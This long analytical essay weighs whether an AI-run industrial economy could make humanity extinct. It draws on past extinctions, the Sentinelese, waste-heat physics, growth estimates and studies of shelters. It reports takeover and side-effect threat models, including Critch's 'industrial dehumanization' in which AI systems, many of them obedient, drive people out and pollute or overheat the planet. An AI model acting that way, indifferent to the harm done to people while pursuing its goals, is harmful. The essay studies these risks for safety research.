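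*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames people for past extinctions. It argues that these quickly followed human arrival in one region after another, and that American animals had survived many earlier climate changes without comparable losses. The post presents this as the scientific consensus and largely dismisses climate as a cause, although researchers still disagree about climate's role, especially on the continents.

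Islands provide the clearest evidence that people caused extinctions. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of human settlement, during a period without major climate change. Ground sloths disappeared from the American mainland more than 10,000 years ago but survived on Cuba and Hispaniola until roughly 5,000 years ago, around the time people reached those islands. A warming climate would not easily explain why the island sloths survived so much longer.

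The timing of extinctions is less clear on the continents. Many American animals died out at the end of the ice age, when temperature and vegetation were changing rapidly. Human footprints in New Mexico appear to be more than 20,000 years old. If that date is right, people lived alongside these animals for thousands of years before most of them disappeared, so first contact did not suddenly wipe them out. In Eurasia, bison DNA shows that populations moved and changed with the vegetation. The steppe bison and one of the two European bison lineages died out, while the other European lineage survived. Their ranges and diets overlapped, so neither range nor diet easily explains which one survived.

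Climate and hunting may also have worked together. A population that had already lost habitat would have needed fewer additional deaths to finish it off, and large animals breed slowly. Suppose that a population would grow at a yearly rate $r$ without hunting, and that hunters kill a fraction $h$ of it each year. Starting from $N_0$ animals, its size after $t$ years is approximately

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{(r-h)t}.$$

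If a population's natural growth rate $r$ is 2% a year and hunters kill a share $h$ of 3% a year, the population falls to a thousandth of its original size in about 700 years. A hunter would hardly notice the change in a lifetime, but it would look sudden in the fossil record. The Virunga gorillas also show how much small yearly losses matter. Veterinarians treated about 2% of the guarded population each year, and losing all of those animals would have cut its growth nearly in half.

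The formula assumes that hunters keep killing the same fraction of a population as it becomes rare. People who depended on one species would probably turn to something else as it became harder to catch. But people who live mainly on common prey can keep killing a rare species whenever they meet it, much as snares set for antelope also catch gorillas. Hunters could therefore have wiped out mammoths without preferring them or depending on them.

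Slow breeding also helps explain which species died out. In 2002, the ecologist Christopher Johnson compared extinct and surviving mammals and found that slow breeders were at high risk whatever their size. The slow breeders that survived tended to live in dense vegetation, and many were active at night or lived in trees, so they would have met people less often. Climate does not so readily explain why these hidden animals did better, though it could also have endangered slow breeders.

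Africa lost a smaller share of its large animals than other continents did. The forum post attributes this to their long evolution alongside humans, which would have given them time to become wary of hunters. It expresses the hope that people could likewise adapt as AI develops. But the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and any species that failed may have died out earlier.

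A commenter on the post points to an even closer comparison, the several other human-like species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens* and are now gone. The causes of their extinction are again uncertain, but being a close relative of the stronger species did not guarantee survival. Neanderthals survive only as fragments of DNA in living people.

### The people of North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a forested island of about 60 square kilometers in the Andaman Islands, an Indian territory in the Bay of Bengal. Outsiders call its inhabitants the Sentinelese but don't know what they call themselves. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Encroaching World Threatens India's Last 'Uncontacted' Tribe* gives a government estimate of 50 people, while Dawn's *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island* (2025) puts the number at about 150. The Sentinelese live in large communal huts,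 use narrow outrigger canoes and carry spears and bows.

Coral reefs surround the island and make landing difficult, but the main Andaman island, which has a city of more than 100,000 people, is only two hours away by boat. The anthropologist Anstice Justin visited more than 30 times on government missions between 1986 and 2004, carrying coconuts as gifts. Indian ships and helicopters could reach the island at any time.

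The islanders have done much to protect themselves. They killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally, in 2018. Justin saw no hostility during the official visits, so their response to strangers may depend on who comes and how. They may also have good reason for caution. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took two adults and four children from the island to Port Blair, the colonial capital. The adults soon fell ill and died, and Portman sent the children back. It is not known whether the islanders remember this.

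India now supports the isolation of the Sentinelese by law. A 1956 regulation protects the indigenous peoples of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and bans outsiders from approaching North Sentinel. Asharq Al-Awsat and Dawn report that the ban extends five kilometers from the island, while Outlook Traveller says five nautical miles, or about nine kilometers. Officials call their policy "eyes on, hands off", meaning they patrol the water and watch from a distance.

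Disease is the most serious danger to the Sentinelese if outsiders reach them. After outsiders settled elsewhere in the Andamans, the Great Andamanese peoples lost as much as 99% of their population, according to the rights group Survival International. The Sentinelese may have little immunity to common infections, and one sick visitor could start an epidemic. Their numbers are uncertain, and an epidemic that killed 40 people would badly damage a community of 150 but leave a community of 50 close to extinction.

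Patrols do not stop everyone. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026. In March 2025 an American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed there for five minutes with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, hoping to become a YouTube star. The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island* reports that he faced up to five years in prison. He served 25 days and paid a fine of about $161, which may not deter other visitors.

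The government could also change its mind and allow commercial or strategic use of the island. The Anthropological Survey of India thought this possible enough to warn, in a policy document summarized in IAS Gyan's *The Sentinelese*, that such use would be fatal to the island's people, and it called their right to the island non-negotiable.

Justin now thinks carefully regulated meetings might help, because officials could warn the islanders about intruders. Survival International replies that the islanders have made clear they do not want contact. A useful warning would also probably require much longer contact, with a greater risk of infection, since outsiders had not even learned the people's name for themselves after dozens of visits. The islanders already treat many strangers as a threat without such warnings.

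Comparisons with animals or microbes can mislead here because the Sentinelese are as intelligent as the people around them, who outnumber them and have more powerful technology. The Sentinelese can judge an offer and refuse it, and Indian officials can recognize that refusal as a reason to stay away. Mountain gorillas have grown in number under constant human supervision, but the same treatment would violate the islanders' evident wishes, even if it increased their population.

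The people of North Sentinel Island are not known to have been displaced from somewhere better, as bison may have been when they retreated into forests. They are a contemporary society living in their own home, and outsiders know little about their history and purposes. The Great Andamanese, who lost most of their people and land, are a closer example of displaced life.

### Unwanted, out of reach or spared

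A population may survive because the stronger party does not want the place where it lives. North Sentinel is partly protected in this way because it has no natural harbor and no one has yet found a compelling use for it. Such protection takes no effort to maintain, but it ends when someone discovers a resource there or the stronger party runs short of land elsewhere.

Distance or a physical barrier can also keep the stronger party out. This was the only protection anaerobes had in mud, and it protected the Caribbean ground sloths until people crossed the sea. But a barrier against people does not stop other dangers. The last woolly mammoths, on Wrangel Island in the Arctic Ocean, died out about 4,000 years ago, before the earliest known traces of people there.

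Finally, the stronger party may want a place and be able to take it, but choose to leave it alone. Polish kings and later Russian tsars protected the Białowieża bison because they wanted to hunt them. That protection collapsed during the First World War, when the rulers could no longer control the soldiers and poachers who killed the animals for food. Survival by choice depends on the stronger party's power over its own members as well as on its motives. Russell's comparison leaves open what motives a machine might have.

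These kinds of protection often overlap, so it is hard to know which one is responsible for a group's survival. The Virunga forests are easy to enter and farmers could use the land, so the gorillas depend almost entirely on people's choice to spare them. Enforcing that choice takes more than 200 field staff. North Sentinel is also easy to reach, but few people want anything there, and patrol boats have mostly been enough to protect it. If prospectors found something valuable on the island, the law protecting it would be much harder to enforce.

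## How an AI economy could make the Earth hostile to people

An AI economy could displace people by killing them or taking their land, as hunters and farmers did to other animals, or by changing the planet around them, as rising oxygen did to the anaerobes. A change in the planet could cause side-effect extinction, which is extinction caused by activity not aimed at the victims. Heat is the simplest candidate for such a change, because every machine gives off heat as it works.

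### Human fragility

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that few large changes to the Earth would leave it fit for people. They start from prepotent AI, their term for technology that would change the planet at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to try. An AI that did not surpass people at everything might still be prepotent if it copied itself faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill a far more complex animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart for material.

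People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, moderate temperatures, a narrow range of air pressure, low radiation and an absence of many poisons. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only inside equipment that maintains Earth-like conditions. Critch and Krueger argue that if an unstoppable change continued, it would probably push at least one of these conditions beyond what people can survive. There are many ways people could die out, even though any particular one may be unlikely.

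The number of ways an AI economy could make the Earth hostile to people matters less than whether anyone or anything looks after human needs. With $n$ independent dangers, each with probability $p$, the chance that at least one occurs is $1-(1-p)^n$, so twenty dangers at 5% each would give 64%. But a system that monitored the temperature for people's sake would probably monitor the air as well, and a system indifferent to people would neglect both. If all twenty dangers came together or not at all, the chance would still be 5%.

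Critch and Krueger also compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill an unprotected visitor. That comparison is too pessimistic, because any changes to the Earth would start from habitable conditions and developers do not pick AI systems at random. They accept that people might survive if developers took enough care, but leave open how much care that would take.

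There is a stronger case that machines would fail to protect breathable air and fertile soil. People have altered the planet a great deal, but they have always needed both, and other animals have benefited from that. An economy of machines would not itself need either.

### Industrial dehumanization

Prepotent AI can consist of many systems. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, criticize the assumption that harm to a whole society must come from one misaligned AI. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes "industrial dehumanization", a process in which many AI systems, most of them obedient, could together cause human extinction.

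The post divides industry into two parts. The "machine economy" includes mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which machines need in order to exist. The "human economy" includes agriculture, health care, education and entertainment, which serve people and are no use to machines. Once AI does all the work in the machine economy, its industries can sustain one another. Mines supply factories, and factories build the robots and trucks that work the mines. People are no longer needed as workers or customers, and the industries that feed them shrink. Critch expects the last people to die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some mix of these.

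Some people would have to go along with this. Critch expects 1 to 10% of humanity to do so and to gain power until machines replace them too. Their motives might include greed, shortsightedness, hatred of humanity or a belief that AIs are humanity's children. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that 1 to 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction to achieve some other goal. This evidence is informal, and people may say such things more readily than they would act on them. But if the estimate is roughly right, making AI obedient would not solve the problem, because obedient AI would obey these people too.

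Critch gives the following probabilities and dates:

- There is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work that people can do, and die out as a result. Most of this risk (28 percentage points) falls before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
- There is a further 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization. Most of this risk (40 points) falls between 2030 and 2040, and the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

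Together these make 85%. The second figure covers only futures in which people have not already lost control, so it implies a 77% chance that humanity would die out in those futures (50 out of the remaining 65). These are personal judgments, and the post gives no calculation for them.

In the comments, one reader asked how dehumanization could cause extinction, since technology that advanced would probably kill people sooner, by accident or as a weapon. Critch answered that extinctions following a loss of control belong to the 35%, and that the 50% includes slower ones that finish as late as 2050. His answer explains how he counts the cases, but not why slow ones should be so likely.

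Another reader noted that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most wealth and political power. On this view, they would mainly need to recognize the danger in time and agree on a response, and AI could help with both. This is a serious objection to a figure as high as 50%. Critch's scenario requires a small minority to prevail over everyone else for a decade or more, which is plausible only if accepting dehumanization brings a large competitive advantage.

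Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, so that businesses with money and influence have a stake in keeping people alive, and has co-founded a health care company partly for this reason. Commenters asked how people could keep favorable laws without economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch agreed that they could not, and that people must keep some such power to survive. Another objection was that machine industries could grow so much faster that industries serving people would become too small to matter. The strength of this objection depends on how fast machine industries would grow, which also determines how soon the planet would heat up.

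### How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. When it comes from coal, uranium or fusion, it adds to the heat that arrives from the Sun. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature:

$$P = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4,$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, $\sigma$ is a physical constant and $T$ is the radiating temperature. The Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, which it can radiate away at an average of 255 K (−18 °C). The surface is warmer, at about 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases trap some of the heat on its way out.

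Suppose that machines add heat equal to a fraction $x$ of the absorbed sunlight. The radiating temperature then rises to

$$T = 255\,(1+x)^{1/4}.$$

For $x = 0.1$ this gives 261 K, an increase of about 6 K. Feedbacks such as extra water vapor and melting ice would probably add more.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put humanity's present energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. A tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs is $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ watts, 600 times as much. Power use would release that much heat after about 9.2 doublings ($\log_2 600$). That would take about nine years if power use doubled every year, or about 277 years if it doubled every 30 years, which is close to the average since 1964.

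Waste heat is unimportant today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that it averages 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of extra warming from greenhouse gases. At 600 times the present power it would reach 24 watts. Their formula has the same form as the one above but starts from the surface temperature of 288 K, so it gives about 7 K of warming for those 24 watts. When they applied it to a smaller amount of heat, it gave 0.36 K, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula seems, if anything, to underestimate the warming.

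Balbi and Lingam also collect temperatures at which a planet like the Earth might stop supporting life as we know it. Their formula gives the power that would produce each one:

| Surface warming | Proposed effect | Multiple of present power | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Global collapse of biodiversity | about 520 | 9.0 |
| 12 K | Large regions too hot for people | about 1,060 | 10.1 |
| 42 K | Large losses of water to space | about 4,300 | 12.1 |

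The biological thresholds are uncertain, but large errors in them would barely change the timing. If people could tolerate twice as much heat, energy use could double only about once more. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even 1% growth a year would make such a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith use a more extreme limit, a surface temperature at the boiling point of water, and find that 15% annual growth would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before that. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula leaves out the greenhouse effect because it starts from the radiating temperature. Starting from the actual surface temperature shortens the time to about 62 years.

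A larger problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent 15% annual growth rate of AI's electricity use to all human energy use. By their own figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Growing at 15% a year, AI's electricity use would take at least 28 years to match humanity's present energy use. Their 67-year figure therefore depends on an assumption about the whole economy that current trends in data centers do not support.

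Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only by reflecting less light than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam estimate that ideal panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so they need five times the area to supply the same power. By the same reasoning, a perfectly black panel with that efficiency would add about 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. The actual amount depends on location, because clouds reflect most of the sunlight that the Earth sends back to space and the sea is already dark.

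An economy that ran on solar panels would run short of land before it overheated the planet. Sunlight on land averages roughly 180 watts per square meter over day and night. If panels converted a fifth of it to electricity, covering all the land on Earth would supply about 270 times the power people use today, or about eight doublings. A tenth of the land, about as much as people now use for crops, would allow nearly five doublings. The builders could start with deserts, but they would reach farmland within a few more doublings.

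### How fast automated industry could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how fast an AI economy could grow. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips that the economy makes itself, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced. Output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, doubling would take well under two years, or closer to two if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

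Growth is much slower now because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Robots would supply that labor. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

The first doublings would take longer, since few robots exist and power plants are expensive to build. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* reports that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though production was doubling every six months.

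Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that full automation could raise growth toward 20 to 30% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adapts a slower scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth climbs from 2% to 18% a year over two decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots might double within months. It notes that duckweed, a floating plant, doubles its mass in under 48 hours. Duckweed shows that matter can copy itself that fast, but making more robots would also require building mines and chip factories.

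If energy use kept pace with output, these growth rates would lead to 600 times the present power in the following times:

| Source of growth rate | Time per doubling | Time to 600 times present power |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, at full speed from the start | 1 year | 9 years |
| Binder, with a slow start | 4 years, then 2, then 1–2 | 13–20 years |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 2.6–3.8 years | 24–35 years |
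| Nachtrieb and Smith, 15% growth in all energy use | 4.6 years | 43 years |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 4.2 years, after 20 years of acceleration | about 47 years |
| Growth in world energy use since 1964 | 32 years | about 300 years |

Energy use might grow more slowly than output, because economies have become more efficient. If energy use doubled only once for every two doublings of output, all these times would be twice as long. Binder's estimate also depends on machines eventually taking over every necessary task. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow only about 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labor ran short. Binder expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argues that the energy a solar-powered factory needs would also limit how quickly it could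 copy itself.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computation, are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century because the economy is so far from them. Waste heat is a much nearer limit, and at 30% growth a year it would become severe in about 24 years. Explosive growth could therefore begin on the Earth, but not continue there for a century.

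Machines need cooling too, so rising temperatures would eventually make further growth on the Earth more expensive. But equipment can run in air hot enough to kill a person, so its owners might not find the heat a serious expense until people were already dying. Each country would also keep the benefits of its own industry, while the heat would spread around the world. Binder argues that even if several governments restrained automation, others would be tempted to go ahead. Governments would be tempted in the same way to exceed any limit on heat.

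### Whether machines would want the Earth

Some writers think that people and machines would have little to fight over because their needs are so different. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, notes that people live in a thin, wet layer at the Earth's surface, while AI "does best in a cold vacuum." Stock thinks AI would prefer space and has no reason to compete for the planet. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* raises the hope that machines, which need neither oxygen nor food, might leave to mine the outer planets, and notes that bacteria persisted after animals evolved.

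The need for energy is the best reason to expect machines to leave the Earth. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an economy that kept growing would eventually have to get energy from elsewhere. Nachtrieb and Smith (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin) report that SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centers. In orbit, the data centers would have almost constant sunlight, and most of their heat would escape without warming the Earth.

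The need for cooling is a weaker reason to put computers in space than Stock suggests. In a vacuum, a machine can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square meter, so a data center that used a gigawatt would need more than a square kilometer of radiators, even if they radiated from both sides. On the Earth, it could lose the same heat by evaporating about 36,000 metric tons of water a day. Water is therefore one reason to keep computers on the Earth, although Stock writes that AI abhors it. In dry regions, people would have to compete with data centers for water.

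The Earth also has the mines, factories and power plants that machines would need to build an industry in space. Even if AIs preferred space, they would probably expand on the Earth first, which matters if growth is fast. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation of 15% growth in AI's energy use, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100. People would hardly notice the waste heat if machines moved their growth into space after five doublings, but after ten, large regions might already be too hot to live in.

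*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so abundant resources in space would not necessarily lead it to leave the Earth alone. The Earth would be a tiny share of the resources available, so AIs might lose very little by giving it up, but they would still need a reason to.

Competition could make it harder for AIs to leave the Earth alone, even if they had a reason to. A Scientific American article describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, one devoted to its people's comfort and the other to acquiring resources and better technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. By the same logic, AIs that left the Earth alone could be outcompeted by others that used it, at least while a useful share of their industry was still on the planet.

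Cyanobacteria did not need the hydrogen and iron that many anaerobes lived on, but the oxygen they released still harmed the anaerobes. Needing different resources can reduce competition without preventing pollution. It can even make pollution worse, because machines that do not breathe have no reason of their own to keep the air breathable.

### Nine years and 100,000 years

Oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up after cyanobacteria appeared, or about 100,000 years in the fast model that Trost and colleagues cite. Even in that model, a microbe that divided once a year would have had 100,000 generations, and many divide far more often. At about 30 years per generation, people would need three million years to have that many.

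Nine doublings would take less than a third of a human generation if each took one year, and nine generations if each took 30 years. Even nine generations is far too short for people to evolve a tolerance for heat. People can adapt in ways that microbes cannot, since they can foresee a danger, move, build and pass laws. They could do a great deal of this over nine generations, but nine years is about as long as governments often take to approve and build a single large power plant.

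Exponential growth would also leave little time between the first clear signs and the worst effects. After five doublings, waste heat would warm the surface by only about 0.4 K, which would be hard to distinguish from the warming that greenhouse gases already cause. Just over four more doublings would bring the warming to 7 K. People would have about 127 years to respond if each doubling took 30 years, and about four if each took one. The upper layers of the oceans would take a year or two to catch up with such rapid heating, which would add a little time.

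Unlike oxygen, heat does not build up in the air for millions of years, because the Earth constantly radiates it away. If the machines stopped or moved into space, the surface would lose much of the extra warmth within decades, although the deep ocean would take centuries to cool and any melted ice sheets would take far longer to return. People sheltering from waste heat might therefore need refuges only until the machines' growth on the Earth ended, whereas anaerobes needed refuges that lasted for billions of years. But people might have just a few years to prepare theirs.

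## Refuges that people would maintain for themselves

Most plans for human refuges assume that a disaster will pass and survivors will come out to rebuild. If machines kept the Earth too hot, people would have to live in their refuges permanently, which few existing plans would allow.

### Bunkers, submarines, islands and space settlements

Beckstead (2015) points out in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that some places already serve as refuges. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. Private companies sell shelters with supplies for six months to five years. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry.

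Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much to the ones people would maintain for themselves. A purpose-built refuge would be decisive only if its occupants survived a disaster and could then help civilization recover when nobody outside could. Many disasters would either leave plenty of survivors elsewhere or kill the people in the refuges too.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, is more hopeful and proposes remote underground shelters for about 150 people each. The shelters would always be occupied, so that nobody could bring in a slow-acting infection at the last minute. Governments would draft the occupants, as courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. Each shelter would have provisions for at least a few decades, a small nuclear reactor to power indoor farms, and equipment for restarting industry on the surface. Jebari compares the cost to that of a $2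 billion submarine, but says it might be ten times higher. Jebari estimates that a Moon colony for 80 people would cost about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets the most demanding standard, surface independence, which means that a refuge needs nothing from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space, and would protect its occupants from desperate survivors as well as from the disaster itself.

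Nuclear submarines come close to this standard because they make their own oxygen and fresh water. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, suggest refitting an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155. Replacing its 24 missiles, which weigh 1,416 metric tons, with the same weight of food and other supplies would sustain the crew for five years at 5 kg per person per day. The submarine would also need an overhaul in port after about five years. In 2017 they thought that a refitted submarine could be ready by 2025 at the earliest, and a much larger "ark" for 2,000 to 5,000 people by 2040. If machines' energy use doubled every year, they would overheat the planet in little more than the eight years needed to refit the submarine.

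Islands are cheaper and can support people for much longer. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) recommends remote islands with fertile soil, fresh water, a harbor, high ground and 100 to 1,000 inhabitants. One candidate is Kerguelen, a cold French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a research station, about 3,000 sheep and no airport. It also has no large trees, so survivors who lost their ships might never be able to leave.

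In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson looked for island countries that could feed themselves after a nuclear war, volcanic eruption or asteroid impact had reduced sunlight. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) lists Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most capable. In a University of Otago news release, the researchers said they knew of no plan for such a catastrophe.

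A refuge that protects people from one disaster may not protect them from another. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on dimmed sunlight, pandemics and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure, and found no place that would withstand them all. Australia was resilient to the widest range, but it would still need foreign trade. The review did not cover AI.

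The table shows how long each refuge could last without outside help, and what its occupants would return to.

| Refuge | People | Time on its own | What comes afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted submarine (Turchin and Green) | 155 | Up to 5 years | An island or coast where the crew can farm |
| Underground shelter (Jebari) | About 150 | A few decades | Land with good soil and water, where they can restart industry |
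| Submarine ark (Turchin and Green) | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | A surface that is safe again |
| Remote island (Turchin and Green) | 100–1,000 | Years to millennia | Resettlement of the mainland |
| Island country (Boyd and Wilson) | Up to tens of millions | Until sunlight recovers | Rebuilding of world civilization |
| Moon colony (Jebari) | At least 80 | Indefinite, if it has its own industry | The Earth, if people can live there again |

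### When there is nothing to return to

Beckstead thinks refuges would help little after very long-term damage to the environment. Turchin and Green think submarines would be useless if the biosphere did not recover within 10 to 50 years. All three agree that no refuge would protect people from a hostile superintelligence, and Turchin and Green add that even a starship could not outrun one.

They do see a use for refuges if a computer virus turned military robots against people. The robots would eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, and people on remote islands or in submarines could wait until then. But an AI economy could build more robots and the power plants to run them, so people could not count on outlasting it.

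In *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction* (2023), the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compares shelters for short and long stays. He writes that people could live on stored supplies for two or three years if they could start farming as soon as they came out. For a stay of decades, they would have to produce their own food, energy, tools and spare parts. Salotti thinks the most reliable shelters would be able to produce three times what their occupants needed, so that they could survive breakdowns. Even then, a problem the designers had underestimated might slowly worsen conditions until everyone died.

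Stored food alone could last longer than two or three years. A person needs about 2,500 kilocalories a day, which about 260 kg of dry rice a year would supply. Rice for 150 people for 30 years would weigh about 1,200 metric tons, less than the missiles on one Ohio-class submarine, and dry white rice can keep for about 30 years if no oxygen reaches it. But any store would eventually run out, so people in a permanent refuge would have to grow food.

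### The energy cost of food grown under lamps

Growing food without sunlight takes a great deal of electricity. Suppose that lamps turn half of their electricity into light that plants can use, that crops store 4% of this light, and that people can eat half of each plant. The share of the electricity that ends up as food is then

$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.01.$$

If 1% of the electricity used to grow food under lamps ends up as food energy, supplying one person with 120 watts of food takes 12 kilowatts of electricity. A shelter for 150 people would need 1.8 megawatts, and one for 5,000 people would need 60 megawatts, not counting power for air, cooling and repairs. The 1% is an assumption based on round numbers, not a measurement from a working refuge. Careful growers with the best lamps might reach 2% or 3%.

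Sixty megawatts is only about three-millionths of the power that humanity uses now. The harder task is to keep the equipment working. Jebari suggests a small reactor such as Toshiba's 4S, designed to run for 30 years without new fuel. The standard version would supply about 10 megawatts, so 5,000 people would need six. After 30 years the residents would need fresh uranium fuel, and eventually new reactors.

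Lamps wear out sooner. A good one lasts about 50,000 hours, or less than nine years if it runs for 16 hours a day. If each lamp used 600 watts, the refuge would need about 150,000 of them and would have to replace nearly 50 a day. Making modern lamps requires semiconductor factories and the chemicals, metals and machinery those factories need.

The refuge would also have to get rid of heat. A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 60-megawatt plant and everything it powered would give off about 180 megawatts of heat. Baum and colleagues suggest carrying the heat away through pipes, putting the refuge near running groundwater, or building it in ice. Absorbing 180 megawatts would melt about 47,000 metric tons of ice a day. Digging deeper makes cooling harder because rock gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometer of depth, and waste heat from the machines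 outside would warm the surface too. Submarines avoid this problem as long as the sea stays cool.

People could save energy by making food chemically, which Baum and colleagues describe as more efficient but possibly less pleasant to eat. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food, each person would need only 1.2 kilowatts. People could also grow crops in sunlight instead of under lamps, but they would then depend on the surface again, where the machines might use the same land for solar panels.

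### Biosphere 2's missing oxygen

In principle, a sealed farm can keep its own air breathable, because growing crops release as much oxygen as people and microbes later use to break them down.

Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, showed how this balance can fail. Eight people entered in September 1991 for a two-year stay. Over the next 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%. Because the site is well above sea level, this left the crew with about as much oxygen as people have at an altitude of 4,000 meters. In January 1993 the managers began pumping in pure oxygen.

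The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues explained the loss in 1994. The builders had put in soil rich in organic matter, and microbes used up oxygen as they broke it down. Plants could have turned the resulting carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete in the structure absorbed much of it:

$$Ca(OH)_2 + CO_2 \rightarrow CaCO_3 + H_2O.$$

The microbes were consuming oxygen faster than plants could replace it, which is also how microbes in coastal mud protect the anaerobes below them. Jebari notes that the crew were also short of food, suffered from depression and split into factions.

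Biosphere 2 received electricity and oxygen from outside, which a permanent refuge would not. Its oxygen took more than a year to fall to a dangerous level, so a short trial could not have shown that the design was safe. People with only nine years to prepare would have little time to test a refuge, find its faults and build a better one.

### How few people could last

Estimates of the smallest population that could last differ partly because they measure different things. One danger is inbreeding. In a population with $N$ breeding adults, the share of genetic variation that remains after $t$ generations is roughly

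$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^t.$$

Fifty breeding adults would lose about 10% of their genetic variation in ten generations, or 300 years, and about 63% in 100 generations, while 500 would lose only about 10% in 100 generations. Ecologists therefore often use the "50/500 rule", cited by Turchin and Green, which calls for 50 breeding adults to survive a crisis and 500 to survive long term. A permanent refuge would need the larger number, plus children and old people. Frozen eggs, sperm or embryos could reduce that number if the refuge had the medical skill to use them.

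A small group might also lack the time to do all the necessary work. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020), each task $i$ would take a person living alone $r_i$ hours a year. In a group of $n$ people, everyone's share of the work falls because they can share tools, buildings and skills. The group can survive if

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{n^{\alpha_i}} < 0.3125\,Y,$$

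where $\alpha_i$ is larger for tasks that are easier to share, and $Y$ is the number of hours in the planet's year. The factor 0.3125 allows for sleep, meals and washing, and for the quarter of the population that is too young or too old to work. For Mars, Salotti finds a minimum of 110 people. This is a rough estimate that assumes modern tools, suitable local materials and good organization.

Estimates for space settlements go much higher, and *Mars Colonization* cites one by Impey of at least 5,000 people. The table compares several estimates.

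| Source of estimate | People | Main basis or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of Polynesia and the Americas, cited by Turchin and Green | About 70 | Genetic evidence from people who settled open land |
| Marin and Beluffi, cited by Salotti | 98 | Simulations of a group over many generations |
| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours on Mars |
| Turchin and Green | 100–1,000 | An island that can feed them |
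| Impey, cited by *Mars Colonization* | 5,000 | Long-term survival off the Earth |

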